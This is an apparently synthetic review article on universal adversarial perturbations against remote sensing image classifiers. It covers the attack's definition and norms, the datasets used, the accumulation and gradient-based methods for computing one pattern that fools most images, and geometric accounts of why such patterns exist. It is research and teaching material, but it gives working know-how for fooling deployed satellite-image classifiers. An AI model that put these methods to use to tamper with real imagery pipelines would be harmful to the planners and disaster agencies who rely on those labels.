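# Universal adversarial perturbations against remote sensing image classifiers

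## What a universal adversarial perturbation is and how it is measured

A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a single fixed pattern of small pixel changes that makes an image classifier mislabel most images it is added to. An attacker computes the pattern once and then adds it unchanged to any image, whether it shows a harbor, a forest or a runway. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that such patterns exist for the leading neural networks of the time for classifying everyday photographs. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adversarial perturbation for remote sensing images*, built one for remote sensing, the imaging of the Earth's surface from aircraft and satellites. Their perturbation caused one network to mislabel 97.09% of a held-out set of images, and they describe the change as imperceptible.

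### From pixels to a label

Scene classification assigns one label from a fixed list to a whole overhead image. Huang and Hu (2026), in *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, distinguish it from object detection, which draws a box around each object, and from semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel. An image with forty boats, two piers and a car park gets the single label "harbor". Planners use these labels to track changes in land use, and disaster agencies use them to map damage. The "scene" is usually a small tile. Xia, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *AID*, describe it as a local area of a much larger aerial image, with content that has a clear meaning on the ground. Because each tile gets one label, an attack only has to change that label.

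A computer represents a color image of 256 by 256 pixels as 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 numbers from 0 to 255, one for each pixel in each of the red, green and blue channels. A convolutional neural network is the usual tool for turning these numbers into a label. Its early layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, multiplying the weights by the values underneath and summing the products at each position. A filter can therefore respond to an edge or a stripe anywhere in the image. The network then sets negative results to zero, and pooling layers shrink the resulting maps. Finally, fully connected layers combine the remaining values into one score per class, and the highest score determines the label. In a small example from the course notes of TU Delft (2022), 12 filters turn a 32 by 32 image into twelve maps of the same size, pooling reduces these to 16 by 16, and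 the last layer outputs ten numbers for ten classes.

The Stanford course notes *CS231n Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* describe the whole network as a single differentiable function from raw pixels to class scores. Training depends on this differentiability. A loss function measures how wrong the network is on an image. It is typically the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Training computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the derivative with respect to each of the 196,608 pixel values. This gives the direction in which a small change to each value would increase the loss, which is most of the information an attacker needs.

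These classifiers are very accurate on clean images. Helber, Bischke and colleagues (2017), in *EuroSAT*, trained a 50-layer ResNet on 80% of each of several datasets and tested it on the rest. It reached 96.42% accuracy on UC Merced, 94.38% on AID and 98.57% on EuroSAT, three collections of labeled overhead images. The four networks that Wang and colleagues attacked scored between 94.18% and 99.75% before the attack.

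### Adversarial examples, one image at a time

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible change could make a strong network misclassify an image. They searched for this change by maximizing the network's prediction error. The same change could also fool a different network trained on different images, which suggested that the weakness was not specific to one training run.

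Their search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $J$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ has one entry per pixel value. The method uses only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value up or down by the same small amount $\epsilon$. Adding $\eta$ to $x$ and clipping any values outside the valid range gives the adversarial example.

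Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why a change of a few gray levels can have such a large effect. The model's score is a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of the pixel values. If an attacker changes each of the $n$ values by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, all the changes move the score the same way, and it shifts by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of a weight. The shift therefore grows with $n$ even though no value changes by more than $\epsilon$. Random noise of the same strength has much less effect because its contributions to the score mostly cancel. For $n$ = 196,608 and weights of equal magnitude, the aligned pattern shifts the score by about 443 times (the square root of $n$) the typical shift from random signs.

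Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. When they attacked small color photographs with $\epsilon$ at a tenth of the pixel scale after preprocessing, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of them. It is less clear how far this reasoning explains universal perturbations. In *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) think that accounts of this kind cover perturbations made for a single image and do not extend easily to one pattern that works on most images.

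### One perturbation for most images

For a universal perturbation the attacker looks for one vector $v$, with as many entries as the image has pixel values, that satisfies two conditions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state them, in slightly different symbols, as

$$\|v\|_p \le \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mu}\left[\,C(x+v) \neq C(x)\,\right] \ge 1 - \delta$$

The left-hand condition keeps the pattern small. The other requires the classifier $C$ to change its label with probability at least $1-\delta$ for an image $x$ drawn at random from the distribution $\mu$ (all aerial tiles of a certain kind, say). The attacker chooses $\delta$, so the word "most" has no fixed threshold. Wang and colleagues instead compare the new label with the correct one, and aim for $C(x+v) \neq c$ on as many images as possible, where $c$ is the true class of $x$.

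The fast gradient sign method computes a new gradient for each image, so the attacker must have the image $x$, its label $y$ and the network parameters $\theta$ at the moment of attack. With a universal perturbation, the attacker runs the optimization once, in advance. After that, the attacker needs neither labels nor the network, and each attack takes one addition per pixel value. The perturbation also works on images the attacker has never seen, which would suit someone able to tamper with a stream of satellite tiles but not to run an optimization on every tile. *Targeted Universal Adversarial Examples for Remote Sensing* (2022) makes a similar case for precomputed perturbations, on the ground that operators usually protect the networks they deploy.

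At a given budget, $v$ can never do better on an image than the best perturbation tailored to that image, since $v$ is itself one of the candidates. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a universal perturbation can still be surprisingly effective. Their algorithm builds $v$ by accumulating small corrections from a sample of images. The resulting perturbations changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of unseen photographs across six networks, without changing any pixel value by more than 10.

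"Universal" has a second meaning in this literature. Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, use it for images that fool many different networks. Their method takes the gradient of a loss at each clean image, so every image gets its own perturbation. *Targeted Universal Adversarial Examples for Remote Sensing* describes their examples as independent of the input image, which does not match their procedure. Success rates for the two kinds of attack measure different things.

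### Measuring the size of the change

Two norms do nearly all the work of saying how large a perturbation is:

$$\|v\|_\infty = \max_i |v_i| \qquad\qquad \|v\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i v_i^2}$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Attackers generally use it as the perturbation budget, epsilon. Wang and colleagues set epsilon at 10. Zhang and colleagues give 10/255 as a popular choice, which is the same budget for images scaled from 0 to 1. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole pattern. Wang and colleagues report it as the perturbation magnitude, averaged over their validation images.

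A limit on one norm implies a limit on the other. With a budget of 10, no entry of $v$ can contribute more than 10² = 100 to the sum of squares. A 256 by 256 image with three channels has 196,608 entries, so

$$\|v\|_2 \le \sqrt{196{,}608 \times 10^2} = 10\sqrt{196{,}608} \approx 4{,}434$$

The pattern reaches this ceiling only if every value moves by the full 10, up or down. The magnitudes that Wang and colleagues report, for their own method and the two older ones they compare it with, run from 3,288 to 4,323, all under the ceiling. Dividing by 443.4, the square root of 196,608, turns them into something easier to picture: a root-mean-square change of 7.4 to 9.7 levels per value. These perturbations spend most of the permitted budget over most of the image. (The calculation also confirms the scale. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, no change to an image of this size could have an L2 norm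 above about 443.)

In a separate experiment, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues limited the L2 norm directly to 2,000. They report that their photographs have average norms of about 50,000 (L2) and 250 (L-infinity), so both of their limits are roughly 4% of the corresponding image norm. On a 256 by 256 image, an L2 norm of 2,000 corresponds to about 4.5 levels per value.

L2 norms are not comparable across image sizes, because the norm grows with the number of pixels even when each pixel changes by the same amount. An L-infinity budget of 10 allows an L2 norm of up to 1,109 on a 64 by 64 image and 10,392 on a 600 by 600 one. Neither norm measures visibility directly. For example, a faint speckle over the whole frame and a bright blotch in one corner can have the same L2 norm.

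### What the attacker knows, what the attacker wants, and what counts as success

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the victim model (the classifier under attack), including its architecture and parameter values. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about it. Xu and Ghamisi divide black-box attacks into two families. Query-based attacks feed the victim many slightly altered images and estimate its gradients from its outputs. Transfer-based attacks compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, a network the attacker has, and rely on the victim having the same weaknesses.

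A white-box success rate for a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) means that the researchers computed the pattern on the same network they tested. The term describes only the computing stage, since adding a finished pattern to an image takes no knowledge of the model. Most methods also need a sample of images to optimize over, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a real attacker may not have the victim's training set.

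An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires one chosen label $t$, so that $C(x+v) = t$. For example, a targeted attack might try to have every tile classified as "forest". The untargeted attacker raises the loss for the correct label, and the targeted attacker lowers the loss for $t$. *Targeted Universal Adversarial Examples for Remote Sensing* adds a narrower variant, which changes the label of images from one source class, such as rivers, to the target class and is meant to leave the labels of all other images unchanged. A perturbation that makes every label wrong is likely to make users suspicious, so the narrower attack could be harder to notice.

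The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of perturbed test images that the model labels wrongly:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of test images with } C(x+v) \neq c}{\text{number of test images}}$$

This is the count that Wang and colleagues use. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report a "fooling ratio", the share of images whose label changes, which can differ from this count when the classifier was already wrong on some images. The success rate of a targeted attack is the share of all test images that the model assigns to the target class $t$. Even with no perturbation, an accurate classifier would assign about a tenth of EuroSAT images to $t$, because the dataset has ten classes of similar size.

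### The datasets

Wang and colleagues attacked classifiers trained on PatternNet, while *Targeted Universal Adversarial Examples for Remote Sensing* used UC Merced, AID and EuroSAT. Zhou, Newsam and colleagues (2017) collected PatternNet's 800 images per class for research on image search, so they favored pictures in which the object of interest fills most of the frame. One pixel in these images covers between 0.062 and 4.693 meters of ground.

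UC Merced is the oldest and smallest of the four, with 100 images per class at about 0.3 meters per pixel. Xia and colleagues note that experiments on it often keep only 20 images per class for testing, so one image changes the result for its class by five percentage points. Their dataset, AID, has 220 to 420 images per class from many countries, at roughly 0.5 to 8 meters per pixel.

EuroSAT is much coarser, at 10 meters per pixel, and its classes are broad types of land such as pasture, river and residential area. Its images come from the Sentinel-2 satellites, which record 13 spectral bands, but Helber and colleagues also released a version with only red, green and blue. The last column of the table assumes three channels throughout.

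| Dataset | Images | Classes | Image size (pixels) | Source of the images | Largest L2 norm at a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternNet | 30,400 | 38 | 256 × 256 | Google Earth and Google Map API, US cities | 4,434 |
| UC Merced | 2,100 | 21 | 256 × 256 (a few differ) | US Geological Survey aerial photographs | 4,434 |
| AID | 10,000 | 30 | 600 × 600 | Google Earth, several countries | 10,392 |
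| EuroSAT | 27,000 | 10 | 64 × 64 | Sentinel-2 satellite, Europe | 1,109 |

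## How satellite and aerial images differ from ordinary photographs

A classifier for satellite and aerial images often has the same architecture as one for ordinary photographs. If it does, and a universal perturbation works better on one classifier than the other, the cause must be a difference in the images, the labels or the training. Papers on remote sensing attacks often cite such differences as a reason to study the field separately, but few test how a given difference affects an attack.

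### No fixed "up"

Most photographs are taken upright, and a network can learn features that depend on this. Overhead images have no standard orientation, so an airplane on an apron can point in any direction. Huang and Hu list varying angles and viewpoints among the reasons why images of one class look so different from each other.

Objects in overhead images can appear at any angle, which could hinder a fixed pattern because the attacker cannot line it up with the content of every tile. It could also help the attacker. A network that has to recognize runways at every angle will probably respond to runway-like stripes at every angle, so the attacker can choose whichever direction works best. Wang and colleagues mention the shooting angle as a difference from ordinary images but did not test its effect. A simple test would be to rotate the clean tiles in steps of 90 degrees, add the same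 unrotated pattern each time, and compare the success rates.

### Ground resolution and repeated views

Ground resolution varies so much in AID that a 40-meter airplane can be 80 pixels long in one tile and 5 in another. A universal perturbation has a fixed structure in pixels, so it cannot match the size of the objects in both. This mismatch may not matter, because a network's early filters respond to small pixel patterns regardless of what they depict.

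In *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment relevant to resolution, though it used a different kind of attack. They assumed an attacker who alters the ground itself and could not subtly recolor a scene several kilometers wide, so they used an opaque square patch of fixed size in meters. Satellites return to the same place every few days, and the vegetation, light and viewing angle change in between. The patch therefore had to work on a series of images, which made it universal across views of one place but not across different places.

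Czaja and colleagues took their images from Functional Map of the World, a public collection of satellite image sequences with 63 classes of buildings and land use. They kept 66 sequences with at least eight usable views each. A view was usable if the classifier labeled it correctly before the attack, it was taken within 30 degrees of vertical, clouds covered less than 20% of the image, and the sun was at least 60 degrees above the horizon. They ran a white-box attack on a DenseNet, a type of convolutional network. For each sequence, they optimized the colors of the patch so that the network would output a chosen label (crop field, hospital, office building or park). They fitted the patch to either the first view or the first four, then pasted it digitally into the center of each view at the correct scale.

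| Side of the patch | Chosen label, fitted to 1 view | Chosen label, fitted to 4 views | Any wrong label, fitted to 1 view | Any wrong label, fitted to 4 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 11.9% | 31.3% | 38.1% | 51.7% |
| 40 m | 15.5% | 44.5% | 43.2% | 61.5% |
| 50 m | 19.2% | 53.1% | 50.8% | 67.3% |

The apparently large improvement from one view to four is weak evidence that the patch carries over to new views. Czaja and colleagues measured success across the entire sequence, which appears to include the views they fitted the patch to. In a sequence of eight, one fitted view makes up 12.5% of the total and four make up 50%. The targeted success rates are close to those shares, so a patch that worked on the fitted views and almost nowhere else could produce similar numbers. The rates for any wrong label are higher, but an opaque 50-meter square over the middle of a scene might cause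 many errors whatever its colors, and the experiment had no plain square for comparison.

Czaja and colleagues found that their attack succeeded more often when the patch covered more pixels. A 50-meter square covers 100 by 100 pixels at half a meter per pixel, but only 25 by 25 at two meters. Many of the classes that resisted the attack, such as stadiums and shopping malls, tend to have large footprints and therefore coarser images. A universal perturbation added to the image file covers every pixel at any resolution. Coarse resolution is therefore an obstacle for patches on the ground, but this finding is little evidence of whether mixed resolutions protect a classifier from a digital pattern.

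### Texture across the whole frame

One object dominates a typical photograph, whereas Huang and Hu describe overhead scenes as many objects scattered over a cluttered background. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) state in *Generating Adversarial Examples Against Remote Sensing Scene Classification via Feature Approximation* that scene classification relies mainly on spatial and texture features. If that is right, it should help the attacker, because a universal perturbation is itself a texture that fills the frame and can interfere with the real texture everywhere.

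A direct test would compare attack success rates on texture-like classes, such as forest, and object-like classes, such as airplane, at the same perturbation budget. PatternNet is not the best dataset for this because its objects are tightly framed.

Some evidence suggests that universal perturbations work by the same mechanism on overhead images as on ordinary photographs. In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) measured the entropy of each layer's activity, which is low when a few neurons dominate. Adding a universal perturbation made entropy fall sharply in the deep layers. They take this to mean that strong features in the perturbation drown out those of the image. They report similar results for all seven networks they examined, one trained on EuroSAT and the others on ordinary images.

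### Few classes and small datasets

The most cited evidence that the choice of overhead dataset matters, outside work on universal attacks, comes from Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Example in Remote Sensing Image Recognition*. They fine-tuned ResNet50 and InceptionV1 on each of the UC Merced, NWPU-RESISC45 and CLRS datasets. They then attacked each image separately with the fast gradient sign method and with its iterative version, which takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. An attack counted as a success only if the network had labeled the clean image correctly and was more than 70% confident both before and after the attack.

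| Dataset | Classes | Images attacked | ResNet50, one step | ResNet50, iterative | InceptionV1, one step | InceptionV1, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC Merced | 21 | 1,680 | 86.3% | 86.3% | 0% | 0.8% |
| NWPU-RESISC45 | 45 | 25,200 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| CLRS | 25 | 12,000 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

(For InceptionV1 on NWPU-RESISC45 the paper prints 0.37% and 11.11%. Its own counts, 28 and 94 successes out of 25,200, give the figures in the table.)

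Chen and colleagues conclude that small datasets with few classes make a network more vulnerable because the boundaries between classes lie closer to the images. Only the ResNet50 results support this, as InceptionV1 shows no such pattern. The number of classes also cannot explain much of the gap in vulnerability, since UC Merced has 21 classes and CLRS has 25. They differ far more in images per class (100 against 600), so dataset size is the more likely explanation, though the datasets differ in other ways too.

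The contrast between the two networks is also hard to interpret. A white-box iterative attack that fails on 99% of images is unusual, and the 70% threshold may be part of the reason, because a network that gives wrong labels with modest confidence would count as robust. The paper also gives no value for epsilon, and the size of the perturbation greatly affects the results. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) tested 23 classifiers of overhead images against the one-step attack. Most stayed above 50% accuracy when the perturbation was small, and most fell below 30% as it grew.

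In experiments on ordinary images, classifiers with fewer classes tended to be harder to attack. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that robustness to the one-step attack fell as the number of classes rose, even with the total number of training images fixed at 10,000. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports the same trend, with some random variation, on three small-image datasets. In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020), merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, into six made little difference, but merging them into four or two made the network much more robust. These experiments all used per-image attacks, so they are only indirect evidence about universal perturbations. They suggest that a ten-class dataset such as EuroSAT should be harder to attack than a 1,000-class one, other things being equal.

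*Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2024) suggests that networks trained on remote sensing's smaller datasets may be more sensitive to adversarial examples. A shortage of images does not seem to hamper the attacker much. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) varied the number of training images for universal attacks on a ResNet-50 that classifies ordinary photographs and found very little effect. Wang and colleagues managed with 50 images per class, 1,900 in total.

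### Networks that start from ordinary photographs

Because labeled overhead images are scarce, developers commonly take a network already trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of everyday photographs, and retrain only part of it. The resulting classifier keeps many of the original filters, and presumably many of the original weaknesses, which is a reason to expect overhead and ordinary classifiers to behave alike. In *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025) used only ImageNet photographs to compute patterns that greatly reduced the accuracy of classifiers fine-tuned for the overhead-image datasets UC Merced and AID.

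### Spectral bands and the atmosphere

Many satellites record more than red, green and blue. A 64 by 64 tile has 12,288 values with three channels and 53,248 with all 13 Sentinel-2 bands. In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, the shift in the score grows with the number of values, so the same perturbation budget would have about 4.3 times the effect if the average weight stayed the same, which it may well not in a trained network. The attacker also needs write access to every band. Someone who alters the ground has even less freedom, because real materials limit which combinations of band values are possible, as Czaja and colleagues point out.

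Per-image attacks have succeeded against models that use multispectral imagery, as Ortiz, Fuentes and colleagues (2018) note in *On the Defense Against Adversarial Examples Beyond the Visible Spectrum*. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing*, consider the threat more serious for hyperspectral images, which record hundreds of narrow bands, because the data have many dimensions and few labels. In their example, a perturbation with a budget of 0.04 reduced a hyperspectral classifier's accuracy to 35.01%. These results don't show that a single pattern would work across many multispectral tiles, and Wang and colleagues used only color images.

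Haze, cloud and changing light affect overhead images much more than close-range photographs. Czaja and colleagues expect these conditions to affect adversarial examples too, but they filtered out the worst of them and did not measure the effect. Haze can weaken a pattern painted on the ground, because light from the pattern passes through it on the way to the sensor, but it cannot weaken a pattern added to the finished image file. It may even make an added pattern more effective by lowering the contrast of the real scene. Some later attacks disguise the perturbation as an atmospheric effect, including the adversarial clouds in *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* and the method in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

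### Radar images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from radar echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. The echoes from many small reflectors within one pixel reinforce or cancel each other, which produces a grain called speckle. Speckle is stronger where the surface is brighter, whereas a universal perturbation adds the same values regardless of brightness. Speckle could help hide the perturbation from a human analyst, but it could also hinder the attack if a network trained on speckled images has learned to ignore fine grain.

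Much SAR work also involves a different task, which is to identify the type of vehicle in an image. The vehicle is a small bright target on a large, mostly dark background. Most of a full-frame perturbation therefore falls on the background, where it has no effect unless the network uses the background in its decision. Success rates measured on these images can't be assumed to hold for images of harbors and forests.

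SAR classifiers are still vulnerable. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 study that applied the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues to SAR images and confirmed that universal perturbations affect them. Chen and others published a follow-up in 2021, *An empirical study of adversarial examples on remote sensing image scene classification*. According to Bai and colleagues, it found that standard white-box attacks succeeded against models for both optical and SAR images. Xu and colleagues add that adversarial examples made on SAR images tended to transfer between models more readily than optical ones. The wrong labels clustered in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022), where most vehicle types were misclassified into only two to five classes.

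### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared universal perturbations on overhead and ordinary images using the same model, budget and number of classes. When Wang and colleagues ran the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on PatternNet with a budget of 10, it reached success rates of 66.35% to 89.29% across four networks. The original results on ordinary photographs, with the same budget, were 77.8% to 93.7%. These results don't suggest that overhead images are easier to attack, but the comparison is loose because the networks, the number of classes (38 against 1,000) and the definitions of success differ.

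Sun and colleagues used targeted universal perturbations to attack one ResNet50 classifier for ImageNet and another for EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. The attack caused 71.4% of ImageNet images and 78.4% of EuroSAT images to be classified as the target class, excluding images that already belonged to it. The EuroSAT classifier was more vulnerable by that measure, but it kept more of its accuracy under attack, 23.6% compared with 13.4% for the ImageNet classifier.

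The number of classes probably explains most of this apparent contradiction. The accuracy figure includes images of the target class, which the perturbation pushes toward their correct label. These images make up about a tenth of EuroSAT and a thousandth of ImageNet. If all of them are still classified correctly, accuracy on the remaining EuroSAT images is only about 15%, close to the ImageNet figure.

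A fair comparison of the two kinds of image could use NWPU-RESISC45, which has 45 classes of 700 tiles, and 45 randomly drawn ImageNet classes with 700 photographs each, resized to match the tiles. Researchers would need to repeat the draw, since 45 dog breeds are harder to tell apart than 45 unrelated objects. They should train the same architectures from random weights on each dataset, because pretraining on ImageNet would favor the photographs, and the networks should reach similar accuracy on clean images. The researchers would then compute a universal perturbation for each network with the same algorithm, sample size and budget, and count how often it fools the network on held-out images that the network had labeled correctly. A random pattern of the same strength would be the control.

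Any remaining gap could come from the images or from the kinds of categories. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) separated the two by blending handwritten digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, so that the same images could be used for either classification task. It found that both the images and the task affected robustness. Blending overhead tiles with photographs would extend that design to universal perturbations.

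## Computing one perturbation by optimising over many images

An attack on a single image only has to raise the classifier's loss on that image. A universal perturbation has to work on thousands of images, although the best perturbation for each one points in a different direction. Two methods optimise the values of the perturbation $v$ directly, while other researchers train a generator network to produce it. Universal perturbations usually have to be larger than single-image ones. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) note in *Universal Adversarial Training* that per-image changes of 2 gray levels often degrade an ImageNet classifier considerably, while universal attacks typically use 10.

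### Adding up small pushes

The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needs a sample of images $x_1, \dots, x_m$, full access to the network, a budget $\epsilon$ and a desired error rate $1-\delta$. It starts with $v = 0$ and takes the images one at a time:

1. Add the current $v$ to $x_i$. If the network's label changes, go on to the next image.
2. If the label stays the same, find the smallest extra push that changes it:
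$$\Delta v_i = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x_i + v + r) \neq C(x_i)$$
3. Add $\Delta v_i$ to $v$, then project the result back into the budget.
4. At the end of each pass, calculate the share of the sample whose labels have changed. Stop if it has reached $1-\delta$, and otherwise start another pass.

The algorithm never uses the true labels, only the network's own labels for the clean images.

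The second step has no exact solution for a deep network, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use an approximation called DeepFool, which treats the network as linear in the neighborhood of the image. Let $s_k$ be the score of the current class and $s_j$ the score of another class. The boundary between them is then at a distance of about

$$\frac{s_k - s_j}{\|\nabla s_k - \nabla s_j\|_2}$$

DeepFool calculates this distance for every other class, steps to the nearest boundary, and repeats the calculation from there until the label changes.

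Projection means replacing $v$ with the closest vector within the budget. For an L-infinity budget of 10, this clips every value to the range from −10 to 10. For an L2 budget, it scales down the whole vector.

An example with two pixel values shows how the steps interact. Suppose that image A changes label when $v_1 + v_2$ reaches 12, image B when $v_1 - v_2$ reaches 4, and image C when $v_1$ reaches 11. The shortest perturbation that changes A's label is $v = (6, 6)$. B then needs a further $(2, -2)$, which gives $(8, 4)$ and keeps A's label changed. C needs another $(3, 0)$, which gives $(11, 4)$, but the budget allows at most 10 per pixel value, so the result is clipped to $(10, 4)$. This perturbation changes the labels of A and B, but no perturbation within the budget can change C's.

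An update that fools the classifier on one image can return another image to its original label, so the algorithm makes several passes. Shafahi and colleagues point out that it is not guaranteed to converge. It looks for a universal perturbation that fits the budget, not the smallest one. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the images, they obtained different patterns for the same network. Five such patterns looked alike, but the cosine of the angle between any two was at most 0.1, so they were almost perpendicular as vectors.

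The patterns carry over well to new images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed them from 10,000 photographs, ten per class. For the VGG-16 network and a budget of 10, the pattern changed 78.5% of the labels in that sample and 78.3% in a set of 50,000 unseen photographs. With an L2 limit of 2,000, the patterns for the six networks they tested changed 82.0% to 90.3% of the labels on unseen photographs. A pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of unseen photographs.

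### Gradient steps on a shared perturbation

The other method treats $v$ like a set of network weights and trains it. Shafahi and colleagues maximize the average loss over $N$ images, with a cap $\beta$ on what each image can contribute:

$$\max_{\|v\|_p \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\left\{ J(\theta, x_i + v, y_i),\, \beta \right\}$$

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so without the cap the optimizer could raise the average by making the network ever more wrong about a few images it already mislabels. With $\beta = 9$, an image stops raising the average once the network gives its correct label a probability below $e^{-9}$, or about 1 in 8,100. This cap made the attack on Inception-V3, an ImageNet network, more successful.

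Each iteration draws a small random batch of images, adds the current $v$ to all of them, and computes the gradient of the average loss with respect to $v$. Because every image receives the same $v$, this gradient is the average of the per-image gradients. Averaging preserves the components that the images share and tends to cancel those specific to one image. The algorithm then moves $v$ along the gradient (or its sign) and projects it back into the budget.

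Shafahi and colleagues compared the two methods on the same 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with a perturbation budget of 10 and ten passes each. The accumulation method cut InceptionV1's accuracy on unseen photographs from 69.7% to 40.7% and took 9,856 seconds. The gradient method cut it to 19.8% in 482 seconds. On VGG16, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 36.0% in 6,076 seconds with accumulation, and to 22.5% in 953 seconds with gradients. The gradient method avoids DeepFool's inner loop and processes a whole batch at once, which suits graphics processors. The comparison fixes the number of passes, so it doesn't show how far accumulation would get with unlimited time.

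The update rule also affects how much the perturbation lowers accuracy. With a perturbation budget of 8, plain gradient steps reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 95.2% to 42.56%. Using momentum, the sign of the gradient, or the Adam optimizer, which rescales each value's step, reduced it to between 13% and 14%.

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) describes a hybrid that keeps the accumulation scheme but replaces DeepFool with projected gradient descent, a per-image attack that takes many small gradient steps. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, however, the simple gradient methods have some of the highest success rates, and they don't need a generator network either.

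Gradient steps also work for targeted attacks, but Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) found in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* that cross-entropy is not the best loss for them, because it involves the scores of all classes. Their preferred loss raises only the score of the target class $t$, and an image stops contributing once that score exceeds the highest other score by a set margin. This margin serves the same purpose as the cap that Shafahi and colleagues use. With "sea lion" as the target and a budget of 10, the five networks tested assigned that class to between 49.4% and 82.8% of ImageNet photographs.

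### Shared boundaries

Neither algorithm shows why a suitable $v$ exists. Sun and colleagues take its existence as a sign that the model has systemic weaknesses that don't depend on the input. Researchers have proposed two accounts of these weaknesses, one based on the geometry of class boundaries and the other on features.

The geometric account starts from a comparison with random noise. On the CaffeNet network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a universal perturbation with an L2 norm of 2,000 changed about 85% of labels, while a random vector with the same norm changed 10%. They estimate that random noise would need a norm of about 20,000 to change the labels of most images. If the decision boundaries near different images had unrelated orientations, the best universal perturbation would also need a norm of about 20,000.

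They tested this by computing the smallest adversarial perturbation for each of many images. Each perturbation is perpendicular to the nearest boundary, so it shows the boundary's orientation. They scaled the perturbations to equal length, made them the columns of a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how much of the collection lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The values fell much faster than for random vectors, so most of the perturbations lay close to a subspace with relatively few dimensions. A random vector of norm 2,000 from the leading 100 dimensions of that subspace fooled nearly 38% of new images, far more than 10% but less than half the algorithm's rate.

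Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, turned this observation into a theorem. Assume that boundaries are flat near each image, that every image is at distance 1 from its nearest boundary, and that the perpendiculars all lie in a subspace of $m$ dimensions. Then some vector $v$ exists with

$$\|v\|_2 \le \frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\delta}$$

such that adding or subtracting it changes the label of at least a share $1-\delta$ of images. Here $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. A linear classifier with $L$ classes has $m = L-1$. With PatternNet's 38 classes and $\delta = 0.2$, the bound is about 50 times the distance to the boundary. Random noise needs a length of the order of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values, or about 443 times that distance for a 256 by 256 color tile.

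The phrase "adding or subtracting" restricts the result, because in a linear classifier with two equally common classes, a perturbation that moves class A images into class B moves class B images further from the boundary. One fixed pattern can therefore fool only half of the images. The bound is also too loose for deep networks, where $m$ is typically larger than the number of classes.

The same paper therefore adds curvature. Picture an image at distance 1 from a boundary and a step parallel to that boundary. If the boundary is flat, the step never crosses it. Now suppose that the boundary bends around the image, so that the image's class region lies inside a circle of radius $R$. The image is $R-1$ from the center, so by Pythagoras the sideways step leaves the circle after at most

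$$\sqrt{R^2 - (R-1)^2} = \sqrt{2R-1}$$

For $R = 100$ this is about 14, and the step works in both directions. If the boundaries around most images bend in the same directions, a short step along one of them will change the predicted label of most images.

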